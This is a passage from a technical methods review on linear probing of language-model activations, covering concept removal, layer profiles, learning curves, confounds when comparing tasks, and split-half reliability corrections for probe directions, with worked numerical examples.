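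On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to their use of different texts for probing and steering. In a sweep over layers, directions nearer the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Separately tuned ridge penalties can therefore distort comparisons of steering effects as well as cosines.

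In other cases, none of the steering directions tried worked. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct, and tried seven ways of obtaining a steering direction from the model's activations, including the probe's weights and the difference of means. All seven changed the outputs, but none changed them as intended, although the evaluations were small.

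Removal can also make a concept look more important than it is. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) considers probes that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, as lightly penalised logistic regression tends to. It proves that such a probe can put weight on unrelated features even when the concept's own features classify every example correctly. This happens if the unrelated features also separate the examples nearest the boundary.

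Suppose the sarcasm probe puts a weight of 0.8 on a sarcasm feature and 0.6 on a feature for negative sentiment, because sarcastic sentences are often negative. A sincere negative sentence has a value of 0 on the first feature and 1 on the second. Removing the probe's direction changes these values to −0.48 and 0.64. The model's sentiment predictions may get worse, and the researcher may conclude that they depended on sarcasm. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, even classifiers that did not use the concept at all lost accuracy on the main task or started using the concept after removal.

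The direction of the error depends on what is wrong with the probe. Random estimation error makes concept removal too weak, while a shortcut makes it remove something else. Tense has little to do with sentiment, so a comparison of how much sentiment predictions depend on tense and sarcasm could show more dependence on sarcasm for this reason alone.

### Claims that a model does not use a concept

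When removal has almost no effect, researchers often conclude that the model encodes a concept without using it. That inference holds only if the removal worked. In the running example it would not have, because the class means are still 2.5 apart for task A and 1.7 for task B. A perfect new probe would score 0.89 on task A, down from 0.98, and 0.80 on task B, down from 0.84, so the model could recover almost as much information about sarcasm as before.

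Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this directly by training a new probe after each removal. The main experiments used five types of small network, each with four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Jiang trained them on three tasks that require tracking a state along a sequence: whether a binary string has contained an odd number of ones so far (parity), the combined result of a series of permutations, and the depth of nested brackets.

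The new probes recovered almost all of the original accuracy, coming within 0.02 of the old probes in 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and training run. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba, a recurrent network, on parity. Jiang had tens of thousands of training sequences, so estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason for the recovery. The networks seem to encode the state redundantly. If an activation contains the same value twice, as (y, y), the old probe may read the first entry, and deleting that entry leaves the second for a new probe to read.

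Jiang then repeatedly fitted and removed probe directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. Deleting all these directions at once while the network ran gave a stricter test of whether the network relied on the information. As a control, Jiang deleted random subspaces of the same size. All accuracy losses below are shares of the network's accuracy above chance.

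Removing only one direction made parity and permutations look encoded but barely used. The networks lost at most 4.9% on those two tasks, while the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy on brackets. Removing the whole subspace raised the loss on parity and permutations to between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with less than 4% for random subspaces. The size of this change is less certain for parity, because an appendix lists single-direction losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

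The stricter test does not give a stable ranking of the tasks either. On the brackets task, removal always reached the limit of 100 of the 128 directions, and removing even a random subspace of that size caused a drop of 31% to 64%. Jiang therefore also compared the tasks with 32 directions removed.

| Network | Parity: probe directions | Parity: random | Brackets: probe directions | Brackets: random |
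|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 52% | 0% | 83% | 4% |
| Mamba-2 | 98% | 0% | 67% | 1% |

The transformer seems to depend more on the bracket directions and Mamba-2 more on the parity directions. The transformer's figure for parity had a standard deviation of 42 points across training runs.

A poor direction produced one of the most misleading null results. Jiang fitted the probes to standardised activations, in which each entry is divided by its standard deviation. Converting the weights back to the original scale means dividing by the standard deviation again, which gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. In a larger pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%. Removing up to 256 directions reduced performance by 89%, compared with about 1% for random directions.

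One of the small Mamba networks gives a better-supported null result. In that training run, removing 23 directions left a new parity probe at 0.514, close to chance (0.5), and the network still solved the task. It evidently did not depend on linearly readable parity at that layer. It may still have used parity in a nonlinear form, which Jiang's procedure does not remove.

### Counting the directions that encode a concept

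The same cycle of fitting a probe, removing its direction and refitting gives the number of directions removed before a new probe fails. Some researchers treat this number as the concept's dimension, so a concept that needs thirty removals seems more spread out in the model than one that needs three.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the count can change when the information does not. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be the sign of S. If the activation is (S, N), the first probe uses S. Removing its direction leaves only N, which carries no information about the label, so the count is one.

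Now let the activation be (S + N, N). It holds the same information, since subtracting the second entry from the first recovers S. The best linear probe does this subtraction, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. That component predicts the sign of S about 65% of the time, so a second probe succeeds and the count is two, even though the label still depends on only one variable. For targets with two outputs, Jin and colleagues show that the total number of directions removed can go from two to four in the same way.

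Simulations with a two-output target used the stopping rule from an earlier study of video models, which had treated such counts as a measure of dimension. With 4,000 examples and unmixed coordinates, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With the coordinates mixed as above, it ran for 3 to 8 rounds, with 8 the maximum allowed. With only 1,000 examples, 5 of the 20 mixed runs stopped after one round.

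This result can also affect comparisons between two tasks in one model, even though the tasks share the same coordinates. In the example, mixing means that an unrelated variable, N, overlaps with the entry that holds S. Tense and sarcasm can overlap to different degrees with other things that vary in the activations, such as topic or sentence length, and their counts can differ for that reason.

The stopping rule adds a second problem because it ends the count when a probe's score falls to chance. In the Gaussian model, for example, tasks A and B each have exactly one true direction. Suppose the researcher fits a difference-of-means probe on new sentences in each round, removes its direction, and stops when accuracy falls below 0.55. Each round multiplies the squared class separation by 2/(k + 2), so k shrinks to 2k/(k + 2). The table gives the number of directions the researcher would count.

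| Examples per class in each round | Count for task A | Count for task B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 15 |
| 200 | 12 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 |

When training data is scarce, each removal misses much of the true direction, and later probes detect what is left. Task A gets the higher count because its classes are further apart, so the leftover signal remains detectable through more removals. The direction of the error therefore depends on why a probe is weak, since overlapping classes lower the count and too little training data raises it.

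Jiang's counts show that the number of directions removed can be a poor measure of a concept's dimension. Parity is a single bit, but removing it from the small networks took an average of 66 to 100 directions, and most types of network reached the limit of 100 in at least some runs. In the pretrained models, Jiang allowed 256 directions, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance, so many of these counts reflect the limit more than the concept.

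### Layer profiles

Researchers often plot a probe's score at each layer and compare the curves of different tasks. If one curve peaks early and another late, they may conclude that the model computes the first property before the second. For example, Bourrel and colleagues found that Whisper's best layers for sex, age and accent were 9, 13 and 17. The sex task had two classes and the other two had five, so the tasks also differed in difficulty.

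Task difficulty alone can change the shape of a curve of probe accuracy by layer. Suppose the class separation doubles between an early layer and a later one for both tasks in the running example. For task A (tense), separation goes from 4 to 8 and accuracy rises from 0.94 to almost 1.00. For task B (sarcasm), separation goes from 2 to 4 and accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.94, a gain about four times as large. On a plot, tense would seem to be present from the start and sarcasm to emerge with depth.

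In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) varied difficulty in a real model. They trained probes to identify spoken words from the layers of XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model. From each probe's errors they estimated mutual information, a measure of how much the activations reveal about the label. With linear probes, the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell.

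The true amount of information about the word cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before. Choi and colleagues attribute the measured rise to a change in the information's form, which makes it easier for a linear probe to read in the middle layers.

They then varied the difficulty by changing the minimum number of recordings a word needed to be included. A lower minimum makes the task harder because it brings in more words, many of them rare. As they raised the minimum, the hump in the middle of the curve gradually disappeared and the curve became flat or falling. When they instead fine-tuned the network's remaining layers as the probe, the curve hardly changed with difficulty.

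The experiment used the same model throughout, so the model cannot explain the change in shape. Changing the minimum altered at once the number of classes, their balance and the number of examples per class, so the experiment does not show which of these was responsible. It also covers only one speech model. Still, it suggests that a peak in the middle layers for a hard task and a flat curve for an easy one are weak evidence that the model processes the two tasks differently.

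On easy tasks, several layers may also tie for the best score. On the bracket task, all of Jiang's small networks scored exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. For Mamba, the layer selected as best was the third in two training runs and the fourth in the other two. Removing the probe direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth. Averaging the four runs would have made the networks appear to vary, when only the choice of layer did. Jiang addressed this by taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

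The layer with the best probe is also not always the layer where removal does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, where removing its direction caused a 19% drop. The largest drop, 30%, came four layers earlier. If a researcher picks the best-scoring layer for each task and tests removal only there, the results may differ between tasks because their probe scores peak at different layers.

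Some differences between profiles remain in a controlled comparison. Jiang trained one set of networks to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and another to predict the depth, using the same bracket sequences. Jiang then probed both sets for the bracket type, at the same positions and on test examples where simple counts didn't help. At the third layer of the transformers, probe accuracy was 0.96 in the networks trained on type and 0.54 in those trained on depth, with chance at 0.50. The label and the probing setup were the same, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

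### Probe outputs used as data

A researcher may also use a trained probe to label new text and then study how often each label occurs. Suppose 50% of one author's sentences and 20% of another's belong to some category, so the true difference is 0.30. The probe flags a share of the sentences equal to

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

If the recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both authors, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

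observed difference = true difference × (recall − false-positive rate).

A probe with 90% recall and 10% false positives has a factor of 0.8, so it shrinks a difference of 0.30 to 0.24. The sarcasm probe in the running example, with 70% recall and 30% false positives, has a factor of 0.4 and shrinks the same difference to 0.12. The tense probe has a factor of 0.88 and would shrink it to 0.26. If the authors differ equally in tense and in sarcasm, the researcher will measure a difference more than twice as large in tense.

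A weak probe exaggerates how common a rare category is, even though it understates how much two groups differ in it. If only 1% of sentences are sarcastic, the sarcasm probe still flags about 30% of all sentences, nearly all of them wrongly.

Unlike the share of a direction that removal misses, this error has a standard correction that needs only the probe's error rates. Solving the first equation for the true rate gives

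true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and applies it to language models that grade other models' outputs. The researcher estimates the two error rates on a sample with trusted labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, a language model judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a recall of 0.871 and a false-positive rate of 0.032, and the study used these figures to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Without the correction, differences in similarity rates would have appeared about 16% smaller.

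The correction removes the bias but increases the noise, because it divides the random error by the same factor. With 1,000 sentences from each author and exactly known error rates, the corrected difference of 0.30 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.05 for the tense probe and ±0.11 for the sarcasm probe. In practice, the error rates are also estimates. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on generative drug discovery that uses the same formula, recommends accounting for this by resampling the validation data along with the main data. It also notes that a weak classifier can leave an interval too wide to be informative.

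The formula assumes that the error rates from the validation sample hold in every group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction will be wrong when these rates vary with the items being measured. Suppose 20% of sentences are sarcastic in both newspaper columns and forum posts, but the sarcasm probe's false-positive rate is 30% on columns and 40% on posts. The probe flags 38% of the sentences in columns and 46% of those in posts. If the researcher corrects both with the error rates from columns, the estimates become 20% and 40%. The correction widens the false difference from 8 points to 20, so the researcher needs trusted labels from each group before applying it.

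## Equalising the probing setup before comparing tasks

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes on Mistral-7B to recognise the genre of a text. The best probe reached an F1 of 0.98 on a dataset of five genres written by a language model, with 290 to 1,159 examples per genre. On a second dataset, of eight genres of web text with 214 to 6,992 examples per genre, the best F1 was 0.71. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the number of classes and the similarity between genres explain the gap. They may be right, but the class balance, the source of the labels and the length of the texts also differed. The total amount of data is an unlikely cause, since the second dataset has about seven times as many texts.

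A researcher can remove most of these differences before comparing tasks. The table lists them in a sensible order to address them, starting with the data because changes to the data affect every later choice.

| Difference | What to do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Cut the larger training set to the size of the smaller, in several random draws | A noisier probe on the larger task |
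| Number of classes | Split both tasks into two-class problems | A narrower question |
| Class balance | Use the same share of each class in both tasks | Data, since the rarest class sets the limit |
| Label quality | Have a second annotator label a sample from each task, and relabel the worse one | Annotation time |
| Text length and format | Match lengths, and put both classes of a task in the same format | Discarded or rewritten texts |
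| Token position | Try the same positions on both tasks | Computation |
| Probe type and tuning | Use one kind of probe and try equally many settings | Computation |
| Layer | Apply one selection rule to both tasks, using validation data | A further split of the data |

### Examples, classes and labels

On balanced data, guessing is right 20% of the time with five genres and 12.5% with eight. Splitting the genre datasets into pairs of classes gives 10 two-class problems from the five-genre dataset and 28 from the eight-genre one, all with a chance level of 50%. Using the same training recipe for every task does not equalise chance levels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used the same optimiser, learning rate and penalty for seven classification tasks, but the tasks still had different numbers of classes.

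Balancing classes can mean discarding most of the data. Taking 214 texts from each web genre would keep 1,712 of 23,323, or about 7%. Giving rare classes more weight in training avoids discarding texts, but the probe still has only 214 examples of the rarest genre to learn from. Imbalance can also arise by accident. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to predict how a model handles an error in its reasoning. One class made up 45% of the full data but 67% of the 2,000 sampled examples, because of the order of the data file.

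Removing examples with doubtful labels can make a task easier as well as making its labels more accurate. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For the last two, Checkervarty kept only examples on which two language-model judges agreed with the intended label. The high-stakes labels came from GPT-4o's ratings, and only ratings of at least 8 or at most 3 counted. Both filters remove borderline cases, which a probe is most likely to get wrong. A researcher who drops disputed sentences from the sarcasm dataset should apply the same rule to the tense dataset.

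### Length, format and paired examples

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes that seem to detect whether a model is being tested. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ordinary user prompts. To match the lengths, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

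Matching the lengths did not remove the effect of format. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe trained on both formats in both classes misclassified only 7.2%. The rewriting worked only for prompts that fitted a benchmark format, and Devbunova had to remove answers that the rewriting model had added. The new probe may also have learned a shortcut, because all of the user prompts but none of the test prompts came from one collection of chats.

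Differences in source are hard to remove when each class has its own dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B told the three types apart with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then predicted the activations from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%.

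Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But each type of reasoning in this design comes from its own benchmark, so subtracting whatever the benchmark's identity predicts gives the three classes almost the same mean activation. A linear probe will then fail even if the original difference came from reasoning. They acknowledge that the subtraction may have removed genuine signal. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the only cue. The other cues could be vocabulary, subject matter or the reasoning itself. Neither the original 100% accuracy nor the fall to chance is therefore evidence about whether types of reasoning have separate representations. A better test would need several types of reasoning within one benchmark.

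One check that takes little compute is to train a classifier on the text alone, for example on its length or its words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) found that such classifiers scored well below its probes, which reached 90%. It also reports no significant difference in question length between classes, but the p-value was 0.053, which is weak evidence that the lengths match.

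Pairing is a stronger control. In most of Checkervarty's harmfulness data, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance. But paired data needs a train-test split that keeps both members of each pair on the same side. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical examples, only one of which contradicts what the model remembers. When Yen split the examples at random, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Splitting by pair raised it to 0.56.

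The random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe tended to give the test example the same answer as its near-copy, which was always wrong because the two had opposite labels. If the sarcasm dataset contained sarcastic and sincere versions of the same sentences and the tense dataset had no pairs, a random split would lower only the sarcasm score. Near-copies with the same label would raise it. The size of the effect also varies. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, keeping all examples from the same question on one side of the split changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

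### Position, probe and layer

The last token of a sentence is a common place to probe, but it may suit sarcasm better than tense, which the model may encode most clearly at the verb. Trying the same few positions on both tasks is fairer than using only one. Checking the tokens themselves is also worthwhile. Yen found that the code had inserted the start-of-text token twice in Mistral-7B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.534. Fixing the error changed both the AUROC and the layer that the selection rule chose.

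Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each probing method and chose among them on validation data, so no method gained from a longer search. The same rule works for comparing scores across two tasks. For comparing directions, a fixed penalty or a difference of means is safer, because separately tuned penalties can make the probes estimate different kinds of direction. Mixing kinds of probe can itself produce a difference in how much the directions change the model's behaviour. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a ridge-regression probe for truth had a validation accuracy of about 72%, compared with 56% for one based on clustering, and its direction also changed the model's behaviour more.

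No single layer is best for every task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured class separation at every layer for nine kinds of true and false statements and found that the peak layer differed between kinds. Choosing the best layer for each task avoids this problem, but choosing it by test score inflates the scores. Suppose the sarcasm probe's true accuracy is 0.70 at each of 32 layers, and the researcher reports the highest of the 32 scores on 100 test sentences. If the errors at different layers were independent, that score would average about 0.79. The tense probe would rise only from 0.94 to about 0.98. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make many of the same errors. Choosing the layer on separate validation data removes it.

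The layer where a probe is most accurate on its own kind of data may not suit the final analysis. For Yen's probe that was layer 20, but on a related task its AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Random directions had AUROCs from about 0.09 to 0.91 at layer 28, so even a high AUROC there needs to be compared with theirs. Plotting the probe's performance on both tasks at every layer shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of layer.

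### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a probe's score against the number of training examples. The researcher trains the probe on random subsets of increasing size, several times at each size, and tests it on the same held-out set throughout. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, more data would probably raise the score.

For the two tasks in the running example, the Gaussian model gives these curves:

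| Examples per class | F1, task A | F1, task B | Cosine with true direction, A | Cosine with true direction, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 3,200 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher with only 200 examples per class can see the start of this pattern. Between 50 and 200 examples, task B keeps gaining about 0.04 with each doubling, while task A's gains are already shrinking.

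In real models, a learning curve can remove an apparent difference altogether. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with up to 590 synthetic conversations per concept. These are the mean AUROCs when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the conversations:

| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
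| 350 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The instruction-following probe scores much lower than the high-stakes probe when both are trained on 80 conversations, but the two score the same with 590. Checkervarty also estimated the best achievable score by training the same kind of probe on the evaluation data with cross-validation. This score was about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the low scores with few conversations did not reflect a limit in the model.

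Checkervarty summarised each curve by fitting a plateau and a half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. Most of this difference came from how well probes transferred from one kind of example to another. Within a single kind, such as unjustified refusals, probes for all three concepts needed only about 7 to 17 examples to reach half of the gain. But a high-stakes probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation scored 0.98 on the others, while an instruction probe scored only 0.80.

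Training sets of the same size can therefore still be unequal in practice. If deadpan remarks and mock praise have little in common in the activations, 200 sarcastic sentences may amount to two sets of 100. The two-Gaussian model omits this because it represents each class as a single cluster. There may also be no substitute for running the curves. Checkervarty tested 118 possible predictors of the half-gain size, including a standard measure of class separation, and none was reliable. The fits are also rough. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten.

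Formal estimates of how much data a probing comparison needs go back to *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The method takes two probes' scores from a pilot study, then uses a bound from learning theory to find the training size at which each probe should fall short of its best possible score by no more than half the gap between the pilot scores. At that size, estimation error should not reverse the ranking. The required size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. The recommended size is about 22,000 training examples for a gap of 0.13 between BERT and a damaged copy of it, and about 325,000 for a gap of 0.034 between BERT and GloVe, a simpler set of word vectors.

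These numbers are best treated as a rule of thumb. In the experiments, about 1,000 training examples were enough for the first comparison and 16,000 for the second. The derivation also undercounts the possible probes, because it multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each can take instead of raising the second number to the power of the first. The correct count would make the recommended numbers hundreds of times larger.

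Zhu and colleagues exclude comparisons between tasks because their significance test needs both probes to classify the same examples. With separate test sets, a researcher can still calculate a confidence interval for the gap. For F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.70 on 200 balanced test sentences each, where F1 equals accuracy, the gap is 0.24 ± 0.07. This interval accounts for chance variation in the test sentences but not for bias from too little training data.

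### Improving the weaker probe

If the weaker probe's curve is still rising, the researcher should improve that probe before weakening the stronger one. Both methods can make the probes equally reliable, but improving the weaker probe brings the measurements closer to the true values. Suppose the true cosines with an exact reference are 0.6 for task A and 0.4 for task B. Raising task B to 800 examples per class gives measured cosines of 0.47 and 0.31. Cutting task A to 50 instead gives 0.32 and 0.21. Both methods show the difference between the tasks, but the measured difference is about 50% larger after improving task B's probe, with similar random noise.

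Besides more examples, cleaner labels improve a probe, and better training texts can too. For one set of tests, Checkervarty had a language model write new generation prompts after seeing real examples, which raised the plateau in probe performance by up to 0.23 AUROC. Generating more conversations of the old kind would not have produced that gain.

Sometimes improvement is impossible. The behaviour may be too rare, as with the model that gave in to distress only 11 times, or annotators may disagree about the labels. The curve may also level off below the stronger probe's score. Task B's F1 can never exceed 0.84, so more data will not raise it to task A's 0.94, although enough data will make task B's direction just as reliable. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model that Checkervarty tested, the instruction probe did not learn the concept from the same conversations that had worked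 in larger models. A nonlinear probe or a probe at a different position might still have detected it.

When a gap remains after these steps, intermediate versions of a task can help locate its cause. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, and the probe's AUROC was about 1.0. With five cities it was about 0.8. Both tasks had 1,400 training statements, balanced classes and almost the same wording. When Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four cities, they found that nearly all of the drop occurred between two and three.

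Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can handle a list of two by checking whether both cities are in the country, but has to count for longer lists. Statements also get longer as the list grows, but if length alone explained the result, the score should have kept falling from three cities to five. The model may also have been unable to answer the harder questions itself, which Poulis and colleagues did not check. Or the probe for longer lists may have needed more than 1,400 statements, which they could not rule out because they did not plot learning curves.

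Even identical setups do not produce equally good probes. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) tested this by building several representations of the same two-class problem. With the same number of labels, the representations produced different learning curves, and the number of labels explained only about 70% of the variation in log error.

Tasks A and B also have matching setups, but task B's classes are closer together, so a probe for task B would need four times as many examples as one for task A to find an equally reliable direction. That ratio comes from the class separations, which are known in this example but not in a real model.

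## Measuring and correcting for the reliability of probe directions

A researcher can estimate how noisy a probe direction is, without knowing the class separation, by fitting the probe twice on separate examples of the same task and measuring how closely the two directions agree. Both fits estimate the same true direction, so their disagreement shows the size of the estimation error.

### Split-half reliability

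The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the task's training examples at random into two halves with no example in common.
2. Fit a probe on each half, using the same settings as for the main probe.
3. Take the cosine between the two directions.
4. Repeat this for about 100 random divisions and average the cosines. The average is the split-half cosine, h.
5. Calculate the reliability, 2h / (1 + h).

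The last step is necessary because a probe fitted on half the examples is noisier than the main probe. Let S be the squared length of the signal in a difference-of-means direction, and N the squared length of the error with all the examples. Halving the sample doubles the squared error, so the probes fitted on the two halves have a cosine of S/(S + 2N). Two probes fitted on separate full-size samples would have a cosine of S/(S + N). The formula in step 5 converts the first value into the second, and is called the Spearman–Brown formula after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who both published on it in 1910.

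In the running example, N is 10 for both tasks, while S is 16 for task A (tense) and 4 for task B (sarcasm). The split-half cosines are therefore 16/36 = 0.44 and 4/24 = 0.17, and the reliabilities are 0.62 and 0.29. The square root of a reliability is the probe's cosine with its true direction, so the researcher has now obtained the earlier values of 0.78 and 0.53 from the data alone.

For a difference-of-means probe, the researcher can also do this without splitting. The squared length of the fitted vector is about S + N, and N can be calculated from the variance within each class and the number of examples. Subtracting N leaves S. Varshney used this subtraction to estimate class separations and showed in simulations that it matters. With 256 examples per class in 2,048 dimensions, a true separation of 3.0 was estimated as 5.00 before correction and 2.99 after, and a true separation of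 0.5 as 4.03 before and 0.44 after. The uncorrected estimates were too high because most of the fitted vector's length was error.

The subtraction assumes that the examples are independent, and so does a purely random split. If several sentences share a topic, both halves will contain that topic, and the two directions will agree partly for that reason. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* by splitting topics instead of sentences. They used pairs of messages on the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They chose a layer using ten topics, then split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight 100 times, each time comparing the sentiment directions from the two groups.

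Across four language models, the split-half cosine at the last token was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a cosine with an exactly known reference would keep 92% to 96% of its true size for the English direction, but only 43% to 76% for the Yoruba direction. A researcher who compared the raw cosines could easily conclude that the models handle sentiment differently in Yoruba.

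Probe accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the probes beat chance across all the models and languages. In Gemma 4 E2B, for example, the Yoruba direction had a split-half cosine of 0.10, yet a logistic probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly. Said and colleagues also found that the difference of means had a higher split-half cosine than the logistic weights in all 23 cases they could test. They used one fixed penalty for the logistic probes, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

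Averaging over many splits makes the estimate only a little more precise, because every split reuses the same examples. For the same reason, the spread across splits is not a standard error. For task B, the typical error in the split-half cosine falls from about 0.03 with one split to 0.02 with many. Said and colleagues instead calculated their intervals by leaving out one topic at a time. Their estimate for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B still ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 when they changed which topics they used to choose the layer.

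Refitting a probe on the same examples with a new random seed does not measure the reliability of its direction, because the estimation error comes from the examples. Overlapping samples share part of this error, so comparing directions fitted on them overstates reliability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from small samples with a reference direction from 500 pairs of activations, on 36 datasets. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. If the small samples came from the same 500 pairs, as the description suggests, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to only about 0.76 between directions from two separate samples of 100 pairs.

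### Dividing by the reliabilities

The correction for attenuation reverses Spearman's 1904 rule by dividing the measured similarity by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

corrected cosine = measured cosine / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If the true cosine between the directions for tasks A and B is 0.6, the researcher measures 0.25. Dividing by 0.42, the geometric mean of the reliabilities 0.62 and 0.29, recovers 0.6. Skipping the Spearman–Brown step would give 0.25 / 0.27 = 0.92, which overestimates the cosine by more than many researchers would expect from a correction.

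An exact direction, such as a vector read from the model's output layer, has a reliability of 1. The table shows the correction applied to the comparison in which both tasks' directions have a true cosine of 0.6 with an exact reference.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half cosine | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Reliability | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Measured cosine with the reference | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.60 | 0.60 |
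| Approximate 95% interval | ±0.04 | ±0.10 |

The correction removes the false difference of 0.15 but makes the values less precise. Dividing by 0.53 also magnifies the random error, so the interval for task B becomes about twice as wide. A real difference between the tasks of less than about 0.11 would be hard to detect from these samples.

The Spearman–Brown formula works well for difference-of-means directions because their squared error doubles when the sample is halved. Logistic probes may not follow this rule, especially when the penalty is weak. Researchers can avoid the formula by training every probe on half the data. They take the cosine between task A's direction from one half and task B's direction from the other, average it over many splits, and divide by the geometric mean of the two tasks' split-half cosines. In the running example, this gives 0.16 / 0.27 ≈ 0.6. Using opposite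 halves also keeps any sentences the tasks share from influencing both directions.

Reliabilities can also show that a low similarity is real. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed language models' accuracy on each question. The changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Noise could have hidden a real correlation, so they calculated split-half reliabilities, which were at least 0.75 for every model after the Spearman–Brown adjustment. With reliabilities that high, a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22. Similarly, if the cosine between the probe directions for tasks A and B were close to zero, the researcher could rule out a true cosine of 0.3, which would appear as about 0.13, or four times the chance fluctuation.

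### When separation is large

Varshney wrote the split-half cosine of a difference-of-means probe in terms of the quantity k from the Gaussian model:

split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/k), where k = n r² / d.

Eleven simulations checked this formula for values of k from 0.77 to 627. Two of them had the same k of 12.5, but one used 512 examples per class with a separation of 10 and the other used 2,048 with a separation of 5. Both had a split-half cosine of 0.758.

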